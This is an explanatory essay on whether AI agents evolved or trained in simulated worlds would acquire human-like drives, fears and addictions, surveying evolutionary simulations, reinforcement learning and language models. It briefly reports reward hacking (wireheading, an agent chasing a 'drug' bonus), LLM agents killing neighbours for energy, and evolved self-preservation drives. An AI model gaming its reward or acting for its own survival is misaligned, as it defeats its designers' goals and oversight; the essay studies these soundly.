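# Whether an AI raised in a simulated world would develop human-like drives and neuroses

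## What is being asked, and what "raised" and "human-like" can mean

AI researchers often develop artificial agents in simulated environments, where an agent perceives its surroundings, acts, and is affected by the results. Humans and other animals inherited many of their wants and fears from ancestors who lived in a world that could feed or kill them. Some writers therefore ask whether an artificial mind with a comparable upbringing would develop similar ones, and whether it would also develop phobias, compulsions, helplessness or addictions.

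Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, built one such world, a grid that can exceed a million squares and hold more than 60,000 agents. An agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material it must gather before it can reproduce. Every action uses a little water and energy. If an agent uses too much, its health drops quickly, and at zero it dies. Agents can also attack their neighbours and eat whatever the victims were carrying. Nobody gave the agents a goal or a score. Each runs on a small neural network that it inherits from its parent with random changes, and agents that live long enough and eat enough leave more offspring. Over many generations, agents with a built-in compass evolved to walk from the water onto dry land, eat there and walk back. Agents with vision evolved to attack rarely, and about 75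 percent of their attacks killed.

Whether an agent in this world craves biomass, or would dread dry land after nearly dying of thirst, depends partly on its design. These agents' networks have no memory and stay fixed from birth to death. An agent can sense that its health is low, and may act differently while it is, but it retains nothing of the episode once it recovers, so any fear it has must be innate. An agent that learned from experience, or one trained on a large body of human writing about thirst and fear, would need a separate answer.

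### Selection, trial and error, and imitation

"Raised in a simulation" can therefore refer to quite different processes, which may not all produce the same kind of mind.

Selection works on a population of agents that copy themselves with variation, and the variants that last longer leave more copies. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a very small example. A simulated body, loosely modelled on a bacterium, moves around a virtual Petri dish under a controller made of twenty numbers. Each controller runs the body for a limited time, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the time is up, a mutated copy of some surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller ever receives a reward or senses how long it has left. The body also gets a weak push towards an outdated estimate of where the food is, but this is not enough to keep it there. Even so, the share of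 time spent near food rose from about 3 percent in the starting population to between 68 and 86 percent in three runs. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right food signals. Populations that could no longer mutate kept steering the wrong way and spent under one percent of their time near food, while populations that still mutated recovered. Individual controllers learn nothing in either case, because all the adapting happens in the lineage.

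Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes a single agent within its lifetime. The agent tries things, something scores the results, and the actions that led to a good score become more likely. Suppose a maze has an exit worth ten points. At first the agent wanders. After it has stumbled on the exit a few times, it learns to turn the right way at the last junction, then at the junction before that, until it can walk straight out. The rule that assigns the points is the reward function, and it strongly affects what the agent learns to seek. If the agent also gets a bonus for standing on a "drug" square, as in Prasad's (2026) *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a large enough bonus makes it stop going to the exit altogether. A trial-and-error learner is an agent that learns only in this way, with no human text in its training.

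That leaves open where the reward function comes from. An engineer usually writes it for an AI, whereas in animals it ultimately comes from evolution, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made it possible to explore this on a computer by judging a reward function on the evolutionary fitness of the agent that learns from it. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates selection and learning together. Each agent inherits a mutated version of its parent's reward function, learns from it during its life, and dies of age or hunger. Animals have roughly this arrangement, in which ancestry determines what counts as reward and experience determines what the animal does to get it. When an engineer writes the reward function by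 hand, the agent still learns, but its reward function has not evolved, so a finding about one arrangement may not apply to the other.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin by imitating human text. Developers train a network to predict how a document continues, which makes it what Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Good prediction takes more than grammar. In a story the paper uses as an example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. According to the paper, this pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

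Models can produce human-like emotional language that nobody intended. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse at the same time. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the later training of Anthropic's Claude models that would directly encourage such expressions, and they think the most likely source is a human-like model of the character. But a model may give an emotional reply only because human writing makes that reply likely, with no underlying state like the human one. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) calls this extrapolation from text and contrasts it with helplessness in laboratory rats, which stop trying to escape shocks after a period of inescapable shocks and cannot have learned this from text.

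An AI can also live in a simulated world without having been formed there. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes language models in a world much like the one that Bejjani and colleagues built. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, reproducing uses 150, and an agent whose energy falls below zero dies. Agents may share energy with their neighbours or kill them for it, and they are not instructed to survive. If such an agent avoids danger, it may have learned to do so from the millions of pages of human writing it was trained on, and the simulated world may only have provided a situation in which the habit appeared.

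### Drive, neurosis and malfunction

A drive is a standing tendency to seek or avoid something, such as food, safety or company, that does not depend on a reason. A hungry animal looks for food without first working out that food would be useful. A robot that looks for a charger only because it has worked out that an empty battery would spoil its errand is acting on a reason, and it should stop looking for one once the errand is over. Shkolnikov defines a drive more broadly, as any control influence that arises from an agent's contact with its environment and determines whether its current behaviour continues, stops or changes. Twenty numbers are enough for a drive in that sense, so having one implies very little about being human.

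Animal drives differ from a simple score, though. Hamidi and Deacon observe that bodily quantities such as temperature have lethal limits, so a drive works less like a total to maximise and more like a condition to meet. They grant that a fixed formula can combine several drives into a single reward, but the limits pose a problem. Suppose the goal is to gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. The best policy may be to forage at random half the time, because always foraging exceeds the budget and never foraging brings in no food. But if an agent only maximises the average of a single score, some policy without randomness always does at least as well as any other, so they conclude that no such score can fully express the goal. An engineer can still write a reward that diminishes when the agent has had enough, but points for food will not by themselves produce hunger as animals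 have it.

"Neurosis" is an older and looser word. Psychiatrists no longer use it as a diagnosis, but it is still a useful name for lasting fear, compulsion, helplessness or addiction that works against the sufferer's interests. That last condition is hard to apply to machines. Schulz and Scheuber cite the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's account of a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it, and they leave open whether a machine can be harmed. They treat a state that an experimenter induces in a machine as, at most, a model of the process behind a human disorder.

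Malfunction is the broader term. It covers any lasting failure of a mind to do what its design, its training or its own goals call for, whether or not people ever fail that way. These three standards can conflict. Prasad's agent on the drug square fails to reach the exit, which is the purpose of the maze, but it makes no mistake by the score it learned from, since the repeated bonus adds up to more than the single reward at the exit. Whether it has an addiction or is doing its task well depends on which standard one applies, and a fair amount of apparent disagreement about machine neurosis comes from this choice. Some proposals do not need the human comparison to be exact. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, suggested modelling harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder so that engineers could borrow methods of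 diagnosis and treatment. This could help even if the disorders turned out to be ones no person has had.

### Four grades of likeness

Suppose an agent is damaged in one corner of its world and avoids that corner from then on. One could make four claims about how closely this resembles human fear, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that the agent behaves as a frightened person would, since that person would also keep out of the corner. A stronger claim is that the behaviour has the same function, because avoidance protects the agent from further damage as fear protects an animal. Shkolnikov makes this stronger claim for the Petri dish but goes no further, calling the analogy with living things "functional rather than mechanistic".

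Likeness of mechanism means that the same internal process produces the avoidance. It cannot mean the same biology, since a machine has no serotonin or genes. Schulz and Scheuber instead compare computations, the steps that turn inputs into behaviour, which a brain and a program could in principle share. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* that most earlier work got language models to write anxious text or act like gamblers, and that such surface resemblance does not necessarily reveal the internal process behind it.

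The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, as an experiment on people shows. Olsson and Phelps, whose study Schulz and Scheuber recount, taught volunteers to fear a particular face. One group received a shock after seeing it, another watched somebody else get the shock, and the rest were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike to the face, as measured by skin conductance. But when the experimenters showed the face too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, only the volunteers who had felt or watched the shock still reacted. A language model is in a position somewhat like that of the volunteers who had only been told. That is a reason to distinguish between ways of forming a mind even when the resulting behaviour looks identical.

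The strongest claim is that the agent feels afraid. There is no agreed test for this in machines. Lee and colleagues chose a theory of mental disorder that does not presuppose subjective experience. Most of the dispute about simulated upbringings is likewise about behaviour, function and mechanism, and people can take any side in it without a view on machine consciousness.

### Where the question came from

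The idea of raising a machine goes back at least to Turing (1950). The mathematician Alan Turing estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind. He thought this was too slow and proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. The teacher would use punishment and reward signals, which make the machine less or more likely to repeat what it has just done. This is reinforcement learning in outline, and Turing noted that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He also thought that rewards alone would carry too little information, and wanted a language in which the teacher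 could give instructions.

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Much of the later argument depends on whether that is true of wants and fears. If people learn most of them from experience, a machine with the right experiences might acquire them too, but schooling will not produce them if they are part of the mechanism.

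From the 2000s on, the argument continued mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected there to expecting human emotions in minds without human ancestry. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Jacob Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs in a closed virtual world where they would believe they were human.

There are three main positions on this question. Some writers think a mind evolved or trained in a sufficiently lifelike world would want, fear and break down much as people do. Others think human drives and faults come from particular inherited mechanisms, which a simulated upbringing does not supply. A third group expects such a mind to have drives and malfunctions of its own, different from human ones.

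## The case that selection in a simulated world would produce drives like ours

One reason to expect human-like drives in an artificial mind is that natural selection produced ours, and a programmer can run selection on a computer. In a world where resources run out, agents that fail to find enough of them die, and later generations inherit the traits that helped their ancestors survive. Selection can give an agent direct wants and aversions, such as a liking for food or a dislike of heat, but not a long chain of reasoning about what keeps it alive. These wants and aversions persist even when the world changes and they no longer help. Human hunger and fear plausibly arose this way, as did some human faults, such as an appetite for sugar that was useful when sugar was rare. On this argument, a simulated population under similar pressures should acquire similar drives and go wrong in similar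 ways.

The early steps are easy to observe. Bejjani and colleagues ran their evolving agents on a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other. Agents that started on dry land soon died for lack of water. Those in the sea multiplied, but some occasionally wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In a typical run with agents that had no compass, this continued until the sea held too little biomass for any agent to reproduce, and the last one died after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland, feed on the biomass the dead had left and return to the sea, and their population was still stable after two million steps. On maps 256 squares wide, all four populations with a compass evolved this habit, and all four without one died out.

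So scarcity reliably kills, but it only produces a useful habit if the agents can sense what the habit depends on.

### Why selection installs wants and not reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly criticizes the idea that machines would have human emotions, but he also gives one of the fuller accounts of why evolved creatures have them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he imagines a single-celled blob that functions best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. At first it drifts, and many blobs freeze or burn. A chance mutation makes the membrane pulse, and the blob swims in random directions, which helps it reach less crowded water. Another mutation makes it change direction when the temperature passes 83 degrees. Over generations that threshold falls to 81, and a matching reaction to cold appears at 72 and climbs to 79. The blob now behaves as if it wanted to be at 80 degrees, although nothing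 inside it represents that number or why 80 is good.

A direct reaction to food or damage can start out crude and improve a little at a time, but a chain of reasoning such as "Food gives energy, energy keeps me alive, and only the living have offspring" is of little use to a creature that has inherited a third of it. Yudkowsky puts the point strongly: "Abstract knowledge cannot evolve incrementally and therefore it does not evolve at all." He adds that by the time any animal could reason about consequences, its ancestors had been reacting directly for a very long time, and selection could not easily replace that machinery because too many mutations would have had to happen at once. His main example is hitting back at an attacker, which people do from anger more than from calculation.

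This part of the argument applies to a simulation if the simulated population starts out as simple as the blob. It applies less well if the programmer starts with agents that can already reason, since they could work out that food is useful without inheriting a desire for it.

### The adding machine

Yudkowsky's next example is about how such creatures respond to something new. He imagines a small machine moving through a universe of numbers. It finds 62, adds 5 to make 67, and moves on. An observer might guess that it adds 5 to everything. But after it adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the observer will begin to suspect that its goal is 67, and will predict that it will add 3 to 64.

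The machine might hold the number 67 somewhere inside it and subtract each time. Alternatively, reaching 67 may have helped its ancestors to reproduce, and the lineage may have picked up separate reflexes, such as adding 4 to 63 in one generation and adding 5 to 62 in another. As long as the machine only meets numbers for which it has the right reflex, nobody can tell these two designs apart from outside. But if it meets 61, a machine that subtracts will add 6, while one made of reflexes may add 8 and finish at 69 without registering a mistake. If conditions then changed so that 68 became the best number to reach, one mutation would be enough to correct the subtracting machine, but the other lineage would have to change its reflexes one by one.

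The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky quotes, wrote that organisms are "best viewed as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer runs the responses that selection gave it, whether or not they still help it survive or reproduce. A person who eats too much sugar is like the machine at 61. The craving works as it did for the person's ancestors, but the surroundings are unusual.

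This gives good grounds to expect that evolved agents will malfunction in unfamiliar conditions, but much weaker grounds to expect that they will malfunction as people do. The machine adds 8 to 61 because of its particular ancestry, and a different lineage that had also evolved to reach 67 might add 2, or do nothing. Producing human errors this way would presumably require an environment close to the one humans evolved in, followed by one close to the modern world.

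Selection also fails to remove faults that don't reduce the number of descendants. Yudkowsky notes that long, inescapable pain can drive a person insane, with no apparent benefit. His main guess is that ancestors who were hurt that badly usually died soon anyway, so whether they stayed sane made little difference to how many children they had. An evolved agent would probably have similar weak points, but in the situations that its own ancestors rarely survived.

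### A goal system centred on the self

Yudkowsky concedes a substantial point to the selection argument, since he sees no reason to expect evolved goals to centre on anything other than the creature that has them. Individuals survive and reproduce, so selection favours goals that refer to the individual who has them. Care for children, relatives and trading partners extends this, because helping them also tends to spread the helper's genes. People's goals have much the same structure, but the "I" in them refers to a different person in each case.

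He does not think that concern for oneself follows from a mind's ability to think about itself. If it did, he argues, a goal system would come to value the goal system, which is the part doing the thinking. People instead value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces. A designed AI would therefore have no particular concern for itself unless someone added it, whereas an agent that evolved by surviving and breeding would be expected to have it. This concern would be a drive in the full sense, unlike the self-preservation of an agent that stays intact only because its other goals require it.

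However, the concession depends on the kind of selection. Engineers could breed AIs by giving variants cognitive tests and copying the best scorers. Yudkowsky argues that selfishness would give no advantage here, because an AI that already wants to solve the test would not do better by also wanting to survive. Even if goals could mutate freely, he expects the winner to be an AI that just wants to solve the problem in front of it. He supports this with reasoning and no experiment, but it seems right that copying, variation and selection are not enough to produce drives like ours unless the agents also have to stay alive and reproduce through their own efforts.

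He also tries to explain a more distinctively human fault, the tendency to hold self-flattering beliefs. He asks the reader to imagine four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks, so nobody has a reason to support her. The second wants to serve the tribe but says accurately that he would do about as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose him. The third wants the perks but claims that she would serve the tribe better than the others, and her listeners, who are good at detecting lies, notice. The fourth also claims that he would do far better than the rest, and he sincerely believes it. He is wrong, but he can make the most attractive promise without lying. In a population of people with accurate opinions of themselves, a mutation that caused this kind of honest mistake would spread.

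Selection would favour self-deception only if agents could compete, cooperate and lie, and if something visible about them, like a human face, revealed what they believed and was hard to fake. Without that last condition, a liar would do as well as a sincere agent, so self-deception would bring no advantage. Yudkowsky thought nobody would create all these conditions by accident.

### What evolved populations have done

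In 1991, Ackley and Littman made an early attempt to evolve drives in simulated creatures. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in, and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves, starting from inherited settings that changed as the creature learned. The evaluation network rated how good the current situation was, using inherited settings that stayed the same for life. If a move led to a situation with a higher rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it, and if the rating was lower, less likely. Ackley and Littman did not tell the creatures that plants were good. Creatures that inherited a high rating for being near carnivores would learn to approach them, and their lineage would probably not last long.

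In the original report, populations that combined inheritance with learning lasted longer than the others. But the report left out most of the settings and contained no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials of each version, for up to 2,000 steps per trial, and measured how long each population took to die out.

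| Type of creature | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Inheritance and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Inheritance only | 837 |

Adding inheritance to learning improved results by about six percent, but creatures with inheritance alone did slightly worse than those that moved at random. This is weak support for the power of selection, though 2,000 steps gives selection very little time to work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried creatures that followed a short list of if-then rules instead of using a neural network. With learning but no inheritance, these lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural creatures that had both, so at this time scale a creature's design mattered more than its inheritance.

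Ackley and Littman ran some populations for more than three million steps and described two slower effects in them. In the first, creatures initially had to learn to approach plants, but over generations this behavior became inborn. The second, which they called shielding, is more relevant to neurosis. A badly mistaken evaluation network did no harm to a creature with good inborn reactions, because those reactions kept it alive whatever the network rated as good. Such a creature has drives that would harm it if it learned to act on them. A change in the world that made its inborn reactions useless might expose these drives, though Ackley and Littman did not observe this.

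Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation fairly easy, because the evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities decided who died and who reproduced. Animals can't sense their fitness so directly. Batali and Grundy therefore built very small worlds with sixteen situations and four actions, in which a situation could raise, lower or not change an agent's fitness. The agent perceived only the situation's number in binary. It inherited a network that rated situations, and it learned to choose actions that led to highly rated ones. In the most favourable world, one type of agent evolved ratings that correlated with real fitness at just over 0.7 after 200 generations. In another world the correlation stopped rising at about 0.25.

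Some of the remaining errors were helpful. One agent rated situations on a scale from 0 to 1. From situation 12 it could reach situation 13, which was harmful, or 14 or 15, which were both neutral. It rated 13 at 0.005, 14 at 0.745 and 15 at 0.000. The agent learned to go to 14, and its unjustified liking for 14 kept it away from 13. Its aversion to 15 was just as unjustified, since 15 was harmless. Something like a groundless preference and a groundless avoidance had evolved in an agent that had no company, no mates and only sixteen possible situations.

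Another type of agent had an inborn tendency that gave it a false picture of its world. It predicted where each action would lead and chose the action with the most attractive predicted result. Almost all its predictions were wrong, but they steered it away from harm. False beliefs can therefore evolve without politics, as long as they lead to good choices. They need not flatter the believer, though, and a solitary agent has nobody to persuade with a flattering belief.

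Batali and Grundy also found that wants became more accurate when agents depended on them. For one type of agent, the researchers prevented good action tendencies from passing to the next generation, so every agent had to learn its behaviour from scratch using its ratings. The ratings evolved to match fitness more closely. This fits with shielding, because selection improves a want only to the extent that it affects what the creature does. Singh, Lewis and Barto's later fitness test for reward functions uses the same distinction between what an agent finds rewarding and what is good for its lineage.

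Richer worlds have produced behaviour that looks more familiar. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes simulated organisms that see an image of their surroundings and can eat, mate, fight, move and turn. Every action uses energy, and so does the activity of their simulated neurons. Dead organisms become food. Genes determine an organism's body and the layout of its brain, and the brain also learns. If a new population cannot replace itself, the program scores organisms on things like eating and mating and breeds from the best, but once the population sustains itself, only survival matters. In several successful worlds, organisms evolved to run away when attacked, or to fight back. In the most recent one, some sought out food and circled it as they ate, and others followed one another in small swarms.

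An observer who calls this fear, anger, hunger and sociability may be picking the wrong drives. Yaeger had not analysed the networks behind the swarms, and one of his other findings shows how easy this mistake is to make. Some populations, which he called "indolent cannibals", hardly moved from where they were born and spent their lives mating with, fighting, killing and eating their neighbours. This way of life evolved even when he removed the food that a death normally leaves behind. Its main advantage was that mates were always nearby, and the eating was secondary. It also depended on a loophole in the early versions of PolyWorld, where parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring, so each birth added free energy to the world. Once Yaeger changed this rule, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, mostly near the corners.

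The swarms and crowds also need cautious interpretation, because an organism can spend its whole life in company without seeking it. Yaeger notes that organisms with poor steering get stuck in corners and along walls, which is enough to produce a crowd. Once the crowd has formed, it is a good place to find a mate.

### What scarcity can produce without sex, kin or groups

Hunger and some forms of caution seem to need very little to evolve. Agents in Bejjani and colleagues' world evolved to seek food and water, and organisms in PolyWorld evolved to flee. These drives match human ones well in behaviour and function, but they also match those of fish and insects, which have faced scarcity and predators for just as long. If scarcity is the only pressure in a simulated world, we should expect drives that are better described as "animal-like" than "human-like".

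Jealousy would need further conditions to evolve, because selection would favor it only if an agent lost something by a partner's infidelity. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, an agent reproduces alone, so it has no mate to be jealous of. In PolyWorld, a child has two parents, but any two organisms that overlap and try to mate at the same moment will produce one, and neither loses anything if the other then mates with someone else. Infidelity might cause a loss if children needed years of care and a parent could end up raising a rival's child by mistake.

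The economist Robin Hanson considers how kinship shapes preferences in "Evolved Desires", a 2008 blog post that is now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In a species that reproduces sexually, a child or sibling carries half of one's genes. Hanson concludes that selection favours valuing resources in a child's hands half as much as resources in one's own. It also favours discounting the future by half per generation, because only such half-relations will be around to use the resources by then. A creature that copies itself has no reason to discount in either way, since its offspring carries all its genes. The self-centred goal system might therefore look quite different in a population of agents that reproduce by copying, because an agent could be self-centred in Yudkowsky's sense and still value its copies' survival almost as much as its own.

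Hanson applies the same reasoning to risk. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to triple a creature's descendants or cut them to a quarter. If the members of a large lineage each take the gamble separately, about half of them win, and the lineage grows by a factor of (3 + 0.25)/2 = 1.625 per generation. If instead a single event, such as a drought, decides the result for all of them, a typical pair of generations contains one win and one loss. This multiplies the lineage by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it shrinks. Selection should therefore favour creatures that accept the gamble when their results are independent and refuse it when they all win or lose together.

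More generally, when gains and losses multiply over many generations, the lineages that last are those that choose the highest average logarithm of growth. The logarithm appears because it turns the product of many growth factors into a sum:

$$\log(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_N) = \log r_1 + \log r_2 + \cdots + \log r_N$$

Each *r* is the factor by which the lineage grows in one period. For the shared gamble, the average logarithm is ½ log 3 + ½ log 0.25, which is below zero, so standing still is better.

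Hanson infers that evolved creatures could be terrified of global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents, and indifferent to contests within their own lineage. Most people, by contrast, probably worry much more about their own accidents than about catastrophes that would end everyone's family line. One explanation is that humans are adaptation-executers whose fears formed in particular conditions, and so only loosely resemble what selection would favour in the long run. In that case, a simulation could get the general selection pressures right and still produce creatures with unfamiliar fears.

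In the discussion below Hanson's post, Carl Shulman argued that evolution would favour creatures that care directly about their lineage's final share of resources. Such a creature would value a one percent chance of getting everything as much as a certain one percent share. Hanson replied that a creature with many risky choices still ahead of it would act as if it valued the logarithm of its share, whatever its attitude to the final outcome. Yudkowsky accepted this for many repeated choices whose effects multiply, but concluded that selection cannot favour one kind of creature over another if they behave identically, even if they ultimately want different things: "Evolution requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate." Reproducing the pressures that shaped us could therefore reproduce our behaviour with a different motive behind it.

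Status, resentment and loyal friendship depend on groups, so selection would not favor them in agents that compete only for plants. Yudkowsky attributes status and resentment to a long history of tribal politics that helped determine who got food and the best mates. Under those conditions, it was an advantage to notice exploitation, resent a low position and try to replace the chief. He explains loyal friendship in a related way. People prefer friends who will stay with them in bad times, and they can partly tell who will, so being truly loyal is an advantage.

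PolyWorld came a little closer to this in one case. Organisms that Yaeger called "dervishes" had evolved to turn rapidly, which kept them from falling off the edge of a world without walls. Different levels of fighting spread through their populations in waves, and neighbours tended to end up at similar levels. This reminded Yaeger of Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Even if the resemblance was real, an organism can return aggression without holding a grudge.

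A programmer could add competition for mates, helpless children, lying and tribal politics to a simulated world. Each addition would strengthen the selection argument for the drives that depend on it. But each would also be a decision to copy part of human history, and the more of that history the programmer copies, the less surprising it would be for human drives to emerge.

### An agent with one lifetime

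Most AI systems that learn by reward have no ancestors from which to inherit drives. If such an agent "dies" in the simulated world, the program usually restarts it with what it has learned. Death is then at most a bad score, and the agent has no inherited fear of it. An engineer can reward eating and penalise injury, and may get an agent that searches for food and avoids danger, but its resemblance to animals then comes from the engineer's choice.

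Even open-ended rewards involve such a choice. *Novelty search* rewards an agent for behaving in ways it hasn't before, without naming food or safety as a goal. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) points out that somebody has still decided that the agent should explore, and that the agent may abandon a habit that helps it survive because something else is newer. Selection in a world of scarcity would tend to remove an agent like that.

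The selection argument applies to agents that evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce. It applies to an agent trained within a single lifetime only if the agent's reward function came from such a process. A trial-and-error learner might still acquire lasting fears or cravings from what happens to it during training, but these would have to result from how it learns rather than from selection.

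## The case that learning from experience would produce fears, compulsions and addictions

People learn to fear dentists or to enjoy slot machines, and on one view this can happen even when nothing is wrong with how they learn. An agent in a risky world must act on little evidence, and even the learning methods that work best on average will leave some learners with lasting fears or cravings. If that is right, an AI that learns by trial and error could develop similar problems.

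Behzadan and colleagues expected something like this in their 2018 proposal to treat AI failures as disorders. They likened addiction to wireheading, in which an agent finds a way to collect its reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage. They also suggested that an agent given a series of extremely harsh penalties in training might develop something like depression or post-traumatic stress. They wanted engineers to compile a catalogue of machine disorders, modelled on psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and to look for unusual patterns of behaviour as symptoms. Treatment would try to preserve anything useful the agent had learned. It could involve retraining the agent in a controlled environment, which they compared to behavioural therapy, or adjusting its reward signal from outside, which they compared to medication. They warned that deleting an agent's memory of harmful experiences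 might make its behaviour worse.

The proposal was a research agenda with no experiments. A heavy penalty resembles a trauma in some respects, but the resemblance doesn't establish whether the penalty has lasting effects on a learner, or why. We need mechanisms to answer those questions, and several are simple enough to work through with numbers.

### False alarms that are worth having

Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, and an attack would cost 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal does best to run whenever

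$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

where *p* is the chance that a lion made the noise, *C<sub>R</sub>* is the cost of the response and *C<sub>D</sub>* is the cost of being there when the danger is real. The example comes from Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, and here the threshold is 1 percent. At exactly that level, a hundred escapes cost 10,000 calories and prevent one attack that would have cost the same, so the animal breaks even although 99 of its 100 alarms are false. If the chance is 2 percent, 98 alarms in 100 are false, and running costs half as much as staying. Nesse puts the share of false alarms at 99 percent for all responses, but this is only true of noises right at the threshold. Noises that sound more like a lion will more often be one.

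Anyone watching this animal would probably call it nervous, and a learner that had worked out the same trade-off would behave the same way. But the nervousness serves the animal's interests, so it isn't a neurosis in the sense used here. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) make a related objection in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, which is that the principle explains why healthy individuals startle easily but not why only a minority have an anxiety disorder.

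Nesse notes that better information would remove many of the false alarms without making the animal less safe. Sharper senses or a longer wait before running may have drawbacks, though. A designer can also change the stakes. If death in a simulated world only means a restart and a penalty of 200 points, and running still loses the agent 100, the threshold for running rises from 1 percent to 50 percent. The same learner would then ignore most noises. So a simulated agent will probably be jumpy if its world penalizes harm very heavily, and in that case curing the jumpiness would be a mistake.

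### Avoidance that protects a mistake

Some fears last even though the feared thing is harmless or good. Suppose a place gives a reward of either +11 or −9 with equal odds, an average of +1 per visit, while staying away gives 0. A learner keeps a running average of its rewards there and stops going once the average falls below zero.

Half of all such learners lose 9 on their first visit and never return. The rest gain 11, so they continue even if they lose on the second visit, which leaves them with 2. If they lose again on the third, their total falls to −7 and they quit too. This happens to one learner in eight, so within three visits five in eight have given up on a place where they would have gained on average. If the others could keep visiting forever, about 86 percent of all learners would eventually quit.

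A learner that wrongly avoids a place will keep avoiding it, because staying away gives it no more evidence. It would eventually correct the opposite mistake, because if the place gave a reward of either +9 or −11, a learner that was lucky at first would keep going back until its losses brought its average reward below zero.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect". They argued that it arises wherever a process repeats what has worked, and that it makes individuals and organisations look averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such trait. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to learners that choose a disliked option less often but don't avoid it completely.

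An engineer could partly fix this by making the learner persist, but 38 percent of learners would still have a negative average after ten compulsory visits, and about 14 percent would after a hundred. If the place were bad, paying +9 or −11, each learner would lose 100 points on average over those hundred visits. Denrell and March found the same trade-off with slower and less precise learning, which makes a learner less likely to reject good options but more likely to stick with bad ones.

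To test whether a cleverer learner could avoid the trap, Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best possible strategy for an imaginary fox. The fox comes across one burrow after another and can dig or walk on. A rabbit is worth +1 and a badger −1. In good country a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, and in bad country three quarters do. The fox knows these figures and that the two kinds of country are equally common, but it doesn't know which kind it lives in. At each step, it also has a 5 percent chance of dying from other causes.

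Each badger triples the odds that the country is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. Under the best strategy, a fox that finds a badger in its first burrow digs again, although it now thinks the country is 75 percent likely to be bad. It gives up once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, when it thinks bad country is 90 percent likely. After twenty burrows, 11.1 percent of the foxes in good country wrongly believed that it was probably bad, while 0.2 percent of those in bad country made the opposite mistake. The first figure is 11.1 percent mostly because, when one burrow in four holds a badger, the chance of ever finding two more badgers than rabbits is (1/3)², or one in nine.

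These foxes make no errors of reasoning, and Meacham and Bergstrom showed that any more optimistic rule would earn less on average. Waiting until badgers were four ahead, for example, would reduce the proportion of wrongly fearful foxes to about 1.2 percent, but each fox in bad country that lived long enough to quit would lose four units instead of two.

Warning signs don't fully prevent misplaced fear or confidence. In a second version, the fox could listen at each burrow before deciding. Badgers were much louder than rabbits in good country but only slightly louder in bad country, and meeting a badger did nineteen times as much harm as a rabbit did good. In good country, 8.8 percent of foxes were too fearful, while in bad country 4.5 percent were too confident. An unlucky run of ambiguous sounds could make a fox too fearful even if it never met a badger.

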